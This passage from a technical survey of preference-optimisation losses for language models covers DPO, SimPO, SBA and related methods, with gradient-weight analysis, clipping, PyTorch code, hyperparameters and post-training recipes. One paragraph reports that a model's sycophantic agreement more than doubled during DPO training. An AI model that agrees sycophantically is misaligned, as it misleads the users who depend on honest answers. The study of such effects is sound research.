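$$v=\beta\,(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l),\qquad \bar\ell_i=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{|y_i|}\quad(i=w,l),$$

and its loss is $-\log\sigma(v-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a target reward margin. With $\gamma=0$ the ratio $e^{-v}$ inverts and there is a well-defined target. Setting $v$ equal to the reward difference gives $\pi(y)=\exp\big(|y|\,(r(y)+c)/\beta\big)$, with $c$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. If the three responses are one token each and $\beta=1$, this is (0.143, 0.286, 0.571), the optimal policy for a uniform reference.

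SimPO normally uses a positive $\gamma$. The ratio is then $e^{\gamma-v}$, and reversing the pair gives $e^{\gamma+v}$. Their product is $e^{2\gamma}$ instead of 1. The different generators no longer have the same minimum, as a single pair with a win rate of 0.8 and $\gamma=1$ shows:

| Loss applied to SimPO's ratio | Best margin $v$ |
|---|---|
| Logistic (SimPO itself) | 2.15 |
| SBA, $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ | 1.39 |
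| KLIEP | 0.97 |

Only SBA at $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ still gives $\ln4$. Its loss is proportional to $\sqrt R=e^{\gamma/2}e^{-v/2}$, so the target margin $\gamma$ only rescales the gradient and does not move the minimum. Kim and colleagues used this setting with SimPO's ratio, in at least one case mixed with the logistic loss. Any gain over SimPO could therefore come partly from weakening or removing the effect of $\gamma$, which changes the target, and not necessarily from ratio matching.

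The logistic version also has a consistency problem. At $\gamma=1$, the optimal margin for a win rate of 2/3 is 1.20, so the margins from A to B and from B to C add up to 2.40, but the optimal margin for comparing A with C directly is 2.15. No policy can match all three margins, even when the data fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless interpret $\gamma$ using a model in which people may abstain, where $\sigma(v-\gamma)$ is the probability of choosing the first response and $\sigma(-v-\gamma)$ is the probability of choosing the second. At $\gamma=1$, people would choose each of two equally good responses 27% of the time and abstain the other 46%. A dataset whose annotators had to choose doesn't fit that model. Zhou and colleagues also derive SimPO's length correction by showing that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is the single probability closest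 to them in total KL divergence.

The ratio that Kim and colleagues build from simplified f-PO, $e^{f(q)}-1$, also usually fails to invert when the two responses are swapped. With Jeffreys divergence, it is 0.414 when both responses are the same, instead of the required 1. The BPO theorem therefore does not explain any gains from combining this ratio with SBA, though those gains may be real.

### What each loss aims for

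The policies below are for the three-response example, with reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and $\beta=1$, or $\tau=1$ for IPO. Where the frequency of pairs matters, the three pairs are equally common.

| Loss | Keeps $\pi^*$ | Best policy (A, B, C) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all BPO losses | yes | 0.263, 0.316, 0.421 | Bradley-Terry reward with a KL penalty |
| EXO, full f-PO | yes | 0.263, 0.316, 0.421 | same target, given a reward model and sampling |
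| Exponential (GPO) | at half the $\beta$ | 0.378, 0.320, 0.302 | same target after rescaling |
| Hinge (SLiC) | no | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | separating winners from losers, then stopping |
| IPO | no | 0.445, 0.312, 0.243 | average win rate; finite margins on unanimous labels |
| f-DPO, forward KL | no | 0.275, 0.266, 0.460 | keeping the reference's variety |
| χ² penalty | no | 0.257, 0.362, 0.380 | limiting over-optimisation |
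| Simplified f-PO, Jeffreys | no | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | a cheap approximation to full f-PO |
| SimPO, $\gamma=0$, one-token responses | no | 0.143, 0.286, 0.571 | no reference model; length-corrected scores |

A method with a "no" in this table can still be the right choice. IPO, f-DPO and χPO deliberately optimise different objectives, and someone who prefers one of those objectives should use the corresponding method. The low-compute form of f-PO is harder to justify, because it was meant to reach $\pi^*$ but doesn't with most divergences.

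## Choosing a generator and coding the loss

Every loss in the BPO family has the same ideal minimiser, so the generator matters only for how training approaches it. The generator enters the gradient through the pair weight, already derived for the weight test. As a function of the model ratio $R=e^{-u}$ it is

$$W(R)=R^2h''(R)+\frac{h''(1/R)}{R}.$$

The first term comes from the recorded order of the pair and the second from the swapped order.

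### One pair and a batch

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,W(R)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big).$$

The bracket does not contain $h$, and $W$ is positive for every strictly convex $h$. The gradient for a single pair therefore has the same direction under every generator, and only its magnitude differs.

| Loss | $W(R)$ | $R=4$ | $R=1$ | $R=0.25$ | $R=0.01$ |
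|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $R/(1+R)$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.0099 |
| KLIEP | $R+1$ | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| LSIF | $2R^2+2/R$ | 32.5 | 4.00 | 8.13 | 200 |
| SBA, $\lambda=-\tfrac12$, $s=4$ | $\tfrac12\sqrt R$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| SBA, $\lambda=\tfrac12$, $s=4$ | $\tfrac14(R^{3/2}+R^{-1/2})$ | 2.13 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 2.50 |
| SBA, $\lambda=1$, $s=4$ | $\tfrac14(R^2+1/R)$ | 4.06 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 25.0 |

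The model gives the recorded winner a 20% chance of winning at $R=4$, 50% at $R=1$, where training starts, and 99% at $R=0.01$. In every row, the weight at $R=4$ is four times the weight at $R=0.25$, as the weight test requires.

A batch update sums the contributions of its pairs, so the weights affect its direction. Suppose a batch has two pairs, one at $R=1$ and one at $R=0.01$, whose margins have perpendicular gradients of equal length. DPO's update is only 1.1° away from the first pair's gradient. The angle is 5.7° with $\lambda=-\tfrac12$, 27° with KLIEP and 89° with LSIF. LSIF's update therefore comes almost entirely from the second pair, which the model already ranks correctly with 99% confidence.

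In the original paper, Kim and colleagues' plots of "gradient magnitude" show $G=W/R$, which multiplies the gradient of $R$, rather than the weight $W$, which multiplies the gradient of $u$. *BSO* works with $W$. For DPO, $G=1/(1+R)$, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as a pair becomes well separated. The pair's effect on the policy still fades to zero, because the gradient of $R$ contains a further factor of $R$, which shrinks.

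### What λ and s do in SBA

SBA's weight is $(R^{\lambda+1}+R^{-\lambda})/s$. Its behaviour is easier to see in terms of the margin, using the hyperbolic cosine $\cosh z=\tfrac12(e^z+e^{-z})$, which equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions. At $s=4$ the SBA and DPO weights are

$$W_{\text{SBA}}=\tfrac12e^{-u/2}\cosh\big((\lambda+\tfrac12)u\big),\qquad W_{\text{DPO}}=\tfrac12e^{-u/2}\,\frac{1}{\cosh(u/2)}.$$

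The DPO and SBA weights both contain $e^{-u/2}$, which the weight test requires for every loss in the family. The remaining factor is even in $u$, and choosing a generator means choosing that factor. DPO's factor shrinks as the margin becomes large in either direction, while SBA's grows, except at $\lambda=-\tfrac12$, where it is constant.

At $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ the two terms of the SBA loss are equal and add up to $e^{-u/2}$, the exponential loss with $\beta$ halved. Kim and colleagues describe its gradient behaviour as close to DPO's, and the two losses' gradient weights are within 25% of each other between $R=0.25$ and $R=4$. Outside that range the gap grows. A pair at $R=0.01$ gets five times DPO's weight, and a pair at $u=-10$, which the model badly misranks, gets a weight of 74 where DPO's is just under 1.

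Moving $\lambda$ from $-\tfrac12$ towards zero slows the decline in weight on well-separated pairs, and at $\lambda=0$ (KLIEP divided by four) the weight levels off at 0.25. When $\lambda$ is above zero, the weight falls at first and then grows roughly as $\tfrac14e^{\lambda u}$. The turning point comes early, at a margin of 0.55 for $\lambda=\tfrac12$, where the model gives the winner a 63% chance, and at 0.23 for $\lambda=1$. So for most of training, a pair receives more weight the better the model separates it, and on a pair with only one label the loss has no finite minimum. The loss is also not convex in the margin when $\lambda$ is above zero.

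Values of $\lambda$ between −1 and $-\tfrac12$ are redundant, so a search over $\lambda$ can start at $-\tfrac12$. Replacing $\lambda$ by $-1-\lambda$ only swaps the two terms of the SBA loss, so $\lambda=-0.9$ and $\lambda=-0.1$ give the same loss.

SBA divides the whole loss by a constant $s$. At the start of training every ratio is 1, so SBA's weight is $2/s$, and $s=4$ matches DPO's weight of $\tfrac12$. A learning rate tuned for DPO is then a reasonable starting point. Without this scaling, KLIEP starts at four times DPO's weight and LSIF at eight times. SimPO's ratio starts near $e^\gamma$ instead of 1, so Kim and colleagues adjusted $s$ for SimPO. For $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ and $\gamma=1$, $s=4.51$ matches the logistic weight.

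Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the loss by a constant is equivalent to changing the learning rate. Optimisers such as RMSprop and Adam divide each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so most of the factor should cancel, though the effects of gradient clipping and limited numerical precision still depend on scale. The factor still mattered a good deal in Kim and colleagues' dialogue runs with RMSprop. Unscaled BA failed with undefined values at $\lambda=1.2$ and above, while SBA trained at every value they tried up to 3. BA's gradient norms grew with $\lambda$, and SBA's stayed close to DPO's.

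*BSO* reports a much lower limit. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, $\lambda=0.2$ worked best, and both helpfulness and safety collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0. These results don't show that 0.6 is too high for ordinary preference training, because *BSO* multiplies the ratio of some pairs by a safety factor of $e^{30}$, so those pairs start with enormous weights that grow with $\lambda$.

### Matching the weight to the data

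The main reason to stay with DPO is that it limits the influence of wrong labels. As the model learns from the correct labels, it comes to rank a mislabelled pair confidently against its label, which makes the pair's $R$ large. If $R$ reaches 100, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.99, and this weight can never exceed 1. The weight is 5 at $\lambda=-\tfrac12$, 25 at $\lambda=0$ and 250 at $\lambda=\tfrac12$, where this one pair counts as much as 500 pairs at the start of training. The Savage loss gives it a weight of only 0.02, but gives equally little weight to a correct label when the model is just as confidently wrong.

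No loss in the family can reduce the weight of suspicious pairs alone. The weight test ties the weight at $-u$ to the weight at $u$, so reducing the influence of pairs with strong disagreement also reduces the influence of pairs with strong agreement.

If some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels has been flipped at random, there is a separate correction. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's library for post-training language models, gives the formula from Robust DPO in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Writing $\varphi(u)$ for the original loss on a pair, it is

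$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(u)-\varepsilon\,\varphi(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the clean label. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a true win rate of 0.8 appears as 0.74 in the data. Ordinary DPO would then fit a margin of 1.05, while the corrected loss fits the true margin of 1.39. The algebra doesn't depend on the logistic loss, so the correction works with any generator, but it requires knowing $\varepsilon$. It suits accidental flips, not real disagreement between people, which the win rate should reflect.

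Giving hard pairs more weight makes sense when the labels are trustworthy, for example because a program has checked the answers. A pair at $R=4$ is then a mistake the model should correct. Relative to a pair at $R=1$, KLIEP and SBA with $\lambda \ge 0$ weight it more heavily than DPO does.

The case for emphasising pairs that the model already separates well is less obvious. Kim and colleagues point to work showing that DPO is sensitive to data quality and that adjusting for confidence can help. If the model and the label agree strongly, the label is probably right. Emphasising these pairs also speeds up the last part of training towards a large optimal margin. When people prefer one response 99% of the time, the correct margin is 4.6, but DPO's weight near that margin is only 0.01, so progress there is slow. At $\lambda=\tfrac12$ the weight there is 2.5. The risk is that the loss will widen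 the margins of 99% and 70% preferences alike, because most datasets have only one label per pair, which is not enough to tell them apart.

With many labels for an isolated pair, every generator estimates the pair's margin equally precisely, because near the optimum the expected gradient towards the correct log-odds and the noise from individual labels both scale with $W$. The weights matter when pairs share the model's parameters, since fitting one pair more closely can worsen the fit to another.

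A cautious approach would therefore be to try DPO first, then $\lambda=-\tfrac12$, which changes little near the starting point, and to try positive $\lambda$ only if the labels are clean and the weight is limited in some way.

### The training loop

Training with a BPO loss follows the DPO loop with a different last line. For each batch:

1. Run the policy on each prompt with its preferred response and again with its rejected response, and sum the log-probabilities of the response tokens.
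2. Do the same with the frozen reference policy, without computing gradients.
3. Combine the four sums into the margin $u$, which is $-\log R$.
4. Apply the loss, average over the batch, and update the policy.

In PyTorch, steps 3 and 4 up to the update take a few lines:

```python
import math
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def pair_loss(pol_w, pol_l, ref_w, ref_l,
              beta=0.1, lam=None, s=4.0, r_min=None):
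    u = beta * ((pol_w - ref_w) - (pol_l - ref_l))   # u = -log R
    if lam is None:                                  # DPO
        return F.softplus(-u).mean()
    if r_min is not None:                            # keep R >= r_min
        u = u.clamp(max=-math.log(r_min))
    if lam == 0:                                     # KLIEP / s
        return ((torch.exp(-u) - u) / s).mean()
    first = torch.exp(-(1 + lam) * u) / (1 + lam)
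    second = torch.exp(lam * u) / lam
    return ((first - second) / s).mean()             # SBA
```

The function `softplus` computes $\log(1+e^z)$, so the DPO branch is the usual $-\log\sigma(u)$.

The first logged loss is also a useful check here. With all margins at zero, SBA starts at $-1/(s\lambda(1+\lambda))$, which for $s=4$ is 1 at $\lambda=-\tfrac12$, $-0.33$ at $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $-0.125$ at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0$ the code above starts at 0.25. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, would disturb the starting margins, but TRL switches it off in both models by default. After the first step, the average margin is more useful to watch than the loss, because losses from different generators are on different scales.

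In TRL, a user can add such a loss without changing the library. Hugging Face's *Training customization* recommends subclassing the DPO trainer and overriding its `compute_loss` method. Its example computes the four log-probabilities, forms their difference, and computes the hinge loss in one final line. A user only needs to replace that line with SBA, and the subclass inherits the data preparation and checkpointing.

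### Working from the log-ratio

The reference code from Kim and colleagues first computes $R=e^{-u}$ and then takes $\log(R+1)$ or powers of $R$. This works for moderate margins, but $R$ overflows to infinity when $u$ falls below about −88 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about −11 in 16-bit floating point (fp16). The gradient of $\log(R+1)$ then becomes zero times infinity, which is undefined. The `softplus` version avoids this because it returns $-u$ for a very negative margin.

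At the other end, $R$ can underflow to zero, which makes $R^{-\lambda}$ infinite. Computing $e^{\lambda u}$ directly avoids this. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $u=110$, the correct value is about $8\times10^{23}$, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent, but computing $R$ first gives infinity. Using the log-ratio does not prevent overflow when the loss itself is too large to represent. At $\lambda=1$ the first term is $\tfrac12e^{-2u}$, which overflows for margins below about −44.

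Rounding the log-probabilities can also cause errors. A response of several hundred tokens may have a log-probability around −400, where neighbouring numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16 are 2 apart. Rounding the four log-probabilities in the margin could shift it by up to 0.4 at $\beta=0.1$. Summing the token log-probabilities and subtracting the totals in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this.

### Clipping the ratio

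Kim and colleagues found that gradients sometimes became very large when $R$ became very small, so they replaced any $R$ below a floor with the floor value. In most deep-learning libraries, a clipped value passes no gradient. At $\lambda=1.2$, for instance, the weight rises from 0.5 at the start of training to 63 at the floor of $R=0.01$, and is zero below it.

The model's probability for the winner is $1/(1+R)$, so a floor on $R$ also limits how high training on a recorded label will push that probability. Floors of 0.01, 0.025 and 0.003 give limits of 0.990, 0.976 and 0.997.

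Clipping moves the optimum only when the true win rate is extreme. Consider a single pair and a floor of 0.01, which the model reaches at a margin of $\ln100=4.61$. If the true win rate is between 0.010 and 0.990, the minimum stays at the correct log-odds. If it is 0.998, the minimum moves to 4.61, because beyond that margin the majority labels contribute no gradient while the rare minority labels still pull the margin back. If the labels are unanimous, the loss is flat from 4.61 onwards. Clipping therefore gives unanimous pairs a stopping point, much as IPO does, but the flat region also means that the clipped loss no longer passes the weight test at every margin.

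Clipping can also distort the fitted win rates of pairs below the ceiling. Suppose B beats A and C beats B, each with probability 0.95. Under Bradley-Terry, C then beats A with probability 0.997, which is above the ceiling. With three equally common pairs, $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ and a floor of 0.01, clipping the C–A loss also lowers the other two margins. Their fitted win rates fall from 0.950 to 0.940, a small error that more data will not remove.

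Kim and colleagues' reason for clipping applies only to positive $\lambda$. They also clipped runs at $\lambda=-\tfrac12$, where the weight shrinks as $R$ does and is only 0.08 at a floor of 0.025. In those runs the floor mainly stops training on pairs that the model has separated, so it is part of the loss being tested and not just a numerical safeguard. Comparing those runs with unclipped DPO therefore changes both the generator and the clipping.

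For SimPO's ratio, they added an upper limit so that badly misranked pairs also have no gradient. The range they used for Llama-3, 0.01 to 100, treats the two orders of a pair alike, but the range they used for Mistral, 0.01 to 30, does not. With the Mistral range, when the margin (including SimPO's $\gamma$) is between 3.40 and 4.61, a majority label still raises it, but a minority label no longer lowers it because its ratio exceeds 30. As a result, some win rates below 0.990 will be fitted as 0.990.

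Capping the cosine factor instead of $R$ limits the weight without moving the optimum, because the factor is the same for $u$ and $-u$. The simplest way to code this is to compute the capped weight, tell the library to treat it as a constant, and minimise $-W\,u$. The gradient is then $-W\,\nabla u$, as in the formula for a single pair, and the capped weight still passes the test. However, the logged loss becomes meaningless, and badly ranked pairs can still get large weights through $e^{-u/2}$.

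### Published settings

The table gives the settings that Kim and colleagues report for the ordinary DPO ratio. All three runs made one pass over the data.

| Run | λ | β | Learning rate | Batch size | Floor on $R$ | Ceiling on win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue | several | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 64 | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| GPT-J, summaries | −½ | 0.5 | 5e-7 | 64 | 0.025 | 0.976 |
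| Mistral-7B, general chat | −½ | as in Zephyr | 8e-7 | 64 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

(Zephyr is an open chat model whose DPO setup they followed for Mistral.)

A floor on $R$ limits the policy much more tightly when $\beta$ is large, because $R$ includes the exponent $\beta$. In the dialogue runs, the probability ratio of two responses could change by a factor of $100^{10}=10^{20}$ before clipping took effect, compared with $40^2=1600$ in the summarisation runs. Using the same floor with a different $\beta$ keeps the same maximum win probability but changes how far the policy can move before reaching it.

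*BSO* used a learning rate of 1e-6, a batch size of 16 and three passes over about 27,000 pairs. It capped the norm of the whole gradient at 10 instead of clipping $R$. TRL's defaults for DPO also use a learning rate of 1e-6, with $\beta=0.1$, but cap the gradient norm at 1. A loss that produces large weights will often reach that cap, and a single heavily weighted pair can then make up most of the update.

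### Memory and compute

A BPO loss takes the same compute as DPO, because both need the same four log-probabilities and the remaining arithmetic involves one number per pair. Kim and colleagues report equal training times for their method and all the baselines they ran, with every run finishing in under ten hours on four GPUs. Of the smaller models in *BSO*, the one with 0.5 billion parameters trained in 20 minutes and the one with 3 billion in 45 minutes, on one H200.

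| Method | Models to train | Other models needed | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, BPO | policy | reference | none |
| Full f-PO | reward model, then policy | reference | several per prompt |
| RLHF with PPO | reward model, then policy and critic | reference | throughout training |

Kim and colleagues ran only the simplified pairwise version of f-PO, so their finding of equal training times does not extend to the full method.

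Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes a TRL option that computes the reference log-probabilities before training. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, this frees about 14 GB, which is useful but modest compared with the roughly 112 GB that the policy, its gradients and the Adam optimiser state take up in ordinary mixed-precision training. It also saves computation if training makes several passes over the data, because the reference model processes each pair only once. The option does not work with streamed datasets or with a reference policy that changes during training.

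### Current recipes and libraries

Several open recipes use DPO, but the leading ones have largely dropped it. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change to DeepSeek-R1, which made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage of post-training in January 2025. Most of the leading 2026 recipes then trained a separate specialist model for each domain and merged the specialists, usually by *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. In this method, a student model generates responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist.

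| Recipe | Released | Main stages | DPO stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | late 2025 | SFT, DPO, RL with verifiable rewards | yes |
| Instella-MoE | 2026 | includes DPO after SFT | yes |
| MiMo Flash v2 | January 2026 | SFT, specialists, distillation | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | SFT, RL on text and images | no |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT, then RL for reasoning, agents and general use | no |
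| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | more than ten specialists, distillation | no |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT, two rounds of distillation | no |

These are outlines, and a specialist's own training may include steps they leave out. None of them mentions a Bregman loss other than DPO.

Lambert and Timbers both worked on Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert says Olmo 3 used a simple three-stage recipe partly because the institute was too small to coordinate many specialist teams.

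A training pipeline that includes DPO may still need a reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes an earlier recipe for 7- and 13-billion-parameter models in which DPO was followed by PPO with verifiable rewards, and PPO's critic was initialised from a reward model.

The choice of preference pairs can matter more than the choice of loss. Olmo 3's DPO data contains 125,000 pairs chosen by a rule about which model wrote each response, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled in the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the judged pairs alone raised the rate less than training on the rule-based pairs alone. A different generator would have had the same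 target on the same pairs, so there is no reason to expect that changing the loss would have prevented the increase.

Training libraries offer little support for BPO losses other than DPO. In August 2026, TRL's documentation listed 15 loss types for its DPO trainer, including the hinge loss, IPO, a pairwise version of EXO and a length-normalised loss credited to SimPO. The only BPO loss on the list was the default, `sigmoid`, which is DPO. TRL can also replace the KL penalty with another f-divergence, but that is f-DPO, which changes the optimal policy. EasyDeL, another training library, offers a very similar list. Anyone who wants KLIEP or SBA will therefore probably have to write the loss themselves.

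## When the shared optimum is out of reach: sparse labels, missing responses and limited models

The guarantee behind the ratio-matching losses assumes exact win rates, comparisons that link all the responses to a prompt, and a policy that can represent any distribution. Training runs usually lack all three. A typical dataset has two responses per prompt and one label per pair, and the network shares its parameters across all prompts and responses.

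### One label per pair

If a pair has only one label, the observed win rate for the recorded winner is 1, whatever the true rate. By the weight test, no loss that preserves the optimal policy can give such a pair a finite target margin. The pair contributes only the term $\varphi(u)$ to the loss, and this term keeps falling as the margin grows.

The generators differ in how much the loss can fall. For SBA with $\lambda>0$,

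$$\varphi(u)=\frac{e^{-(1+\lambda)u}}{s(1+\lambda)}-\frac{e^{\lambda u}}{s\lambda}.$$

When $\lambda>0$, the first term goes to zero and the second to minus infinity as $u$ grows, so the loss has no lower bound. At $\lambda=0$ the loss is $(e^{-u}-u)/s$, which also falls without limit, but only linearly. When $\lambda$ is between −1 and 0, $-1/\lambda$ is positive, so both terms are positive and the loss falls towards zero but never below it.

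Without a lower bound, a large margin on one pair can offset a mistake on another. Suppose there are two pairs with one label each. One policy has margins of 3 and 3, and another has margins of 6 and −3, so it ranks the second pair wrongly. The table gives each policy's total loss, with $s=4$ for SBA.

| Loss | Margins 3 and 3 | Margins 6 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 3.05 |
| SBA, $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ | 0.45 | 4.53 |
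| SBA, $\lambda=0$ | −1.48 | 4.27 |
| SBA, $\lambda=1$ | −10.0 | −50.4 |

At $\lambda=1$ the policy with the mistake has by far the lower loss. At $\lambda=0$ it doesn't, because the gain from a larger margin is only linear while the penalty for a wrong ranking is exponential.

In training, the symptom is an average margin that never levels off. The training loss still looks normal, so one has to check the loss on held-out pairs. With a true win rate of 0.8, the expected DPO loss is 0.500 at the correct margin but 1.007 at a margin of 5, which is worse than the 0.693 of an untrained policy. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs would not reveal the problem, since both margins have the same sign.

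Shared parameters reduce these problems. When many similar prompts have conflicting labels, the conflicts partly replace the missing minority labels, at least until the network memorises individual pairs. The risk of memorisation is a good reason to make few passes over the data.

The correction for randomly flipped labels, described with the other coding choices, worsens the problem on pairs with one label. It subtracts a multiple of $\varphi(-u)$, which for DPO grows in proportion to the margin, so the corrected DPO loss on such a pair also falls without limit.

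### The same overfitting in ratio estimation

Kato and Teshima, in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, describe this problem for ratio estimators in general and call it *train-loss hacking*. A Bregman loss averages one term over the denominator samples and another over the numerator samples. A flexible network can fit the two sets separately, as if the distributions did not overlap, and push the ratio towards zero on the denominator samples and as high as possible on the numerator samples. This can happen even when the true ratio is moderate everywhere.

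BPO uses the recorded pairs as denominator samples and the reversed pairs as numerator samples. A pair with one label appears in only one order in each set, so nothing prevents the network from separating the two sets completely.

Kato and Teshima find that a lower bound on the loss, which logistic regression has and LSIF and KLIEP lack, doesn't solve the problem, because training still pushes the ratio to the end of its range. Capping the network's output also failed, because the ratio then stuck to the cap.

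They also estimated the ratio of two 50-dimensional normal distributions from 1,000 samples of each. A neural network trained with LSIF had a mean squared error of 8.7, compared with 1.8 for a less flexible kernel method. In ten dimensions the network did better, with an error of 1.3 compared with 2.4. Their correction, at its best setting, reduced the network's error in 50 dimensions to 1.6.

The correction uses a fact that finite samples can violate. Suppose the true ratio never exceeds some $\bar R$, and choose a positive $C$ below $1/\bar R$. Then $p_{\text{de}}-C\,p_{\text{nu}}$ is never negative, so for any non-negative function $\ell$ of the model ratio,

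$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{de}}[\ell]-C\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{nu}}[\ell]\ \ge\ 0.$$

Kato and Teshima rearrange the loss to contain a difference of this kind, and replace the difference with zero whenever its sample value is negative.

For the KLIEP loss on preference pairs, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log R_\theta+\frac{C}{R_\theta}\Big]+\max\!\Big(0,\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R_\theta-\frac{C}{R_\theta}\Big]\Big).$$

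When the second average is positive, the terms add up to the usual $R_\theta+\log R_\theta$. If every pair has a single label, the loss is lowest when each pair has $R_\theta=C$. With $C=0.01$, this gives a margin of 4.6, or a win probability of 0.990. Clipping $R$ would stop training at a similar point but leave the loss flat beyond it, whereas the corrected loss rises again.

With unlimited data, and if no true odds exceed $\bar R$, the second average is never negative, so the correction has no effect and the optimal policy is unchanged. With sparse labels, the correction sets a stopping point, but that point is the same for a 60% preference as for a 98% one. Kato and Teshima tested the method on images and synthetic data, so their results don't show how well it would work on language models.

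### Taking the target from a reward model

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, give each pair its own finite target. They fit an ordinary reward model $\hat r$ to the preferences, then train the policy so that its margins match the differences in reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)-u(x,y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

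Here $u(x,y_1,y_2)$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The pairs need no labels, so training can include responses that nobody compared. A reward model is also easier to regularise than a policy. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the responses are sufficiently diverse, this loss leads to the same policy as RLHF with $\hat r$. The method brings back the reward model that DPO removed, but that model can score all the responses once, in parallel, before policy training starts.

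A policy trained against a single reward model will copy that model's mistakes. To guard against this, the policy can also be trained against a family of plausible reward models to maximise the worst-case improvement, which amounts to adding a KL term to the loss. In experiments, these methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

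The idea also works with a Bregman loss. If the reward model gives $y_1$ a probability $q$ of winning, the training loss becomes $q\,\varphi(u)+(1-q)\,\varphi(-u)$. Its minimum is at the log-odds of $q$ for every generator, by the weight test. Mixing the two terms also restores the lower bound for $\lambda\ge0$, because $\varphi(-u)$ grows like $e^{(1+\lambda)u}$ while $\varphi(u)$ falls no faster than $e^{\lambda u}$.

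### Responses that nobody compared

Fisch and colleagues also show that a sparse dataset does little to constrain the policy as a whole. Suppose that no response appears in more than one pair and that training can set each response's probability freely. The DPO loss then approaches its lower limit as long as the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero and those of the preferred responses stay above zero, regardless of how the policy distributes the remaining probability.

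In the three-response example, suppose the data contain only one comparison, in which C beat A. The policies (0, 0.4, 0.6) and (0, 0.999, 0.001) both have zero loss. The second puts nearly all the probability on B, which was never compared, and makes the preferred response, C, very unlikely. According to Fisch and colleagues, changing $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but "cannot alter the final destination".

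More labels for the same pair would make the margin finite but still fix only the ratio of C to A. With one pair per prompt, every BPO loss therefore leaves the combined probability of the two responses unconstrained, and the network and the optimiser determine its final value.

The preferred response can lose probability even when the loss falls steadily, as long as the rejected response loses more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. Earlier researchers had attributed it to limited model capacity, interactions between many training examples, or the initial fine-tuning. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses.

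In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, training to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. These figures are averages over ten prompts, at the lowest point in training. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. The shift was harmless when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", because although "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, the probability went to other spellings of yes. Results were similar for models without the initial fine-tuning, and for IPO, which has a finite target margin.

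The reason lies in the last layer of the network. The model summarises the prompt in a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and gives each token $v$ a score $\langle W_v,h\rangle$, where $W_v$ is a vector belonging to that token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of $\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$ with respect to $h$ is $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, so a training step moves $h$ in that direction and changes the score of any token $v$ in proportion to

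$$\langle W_v,\ W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Training on "No" over "Never" moves $h$ in the direction (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to $h$ lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
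| Before training | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After one step | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| After two steps | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

The log-ratio of "No" to "Never" rises by 2 at each step, as the loss requires. But the vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the difference between them points towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the two responses, the score is

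$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

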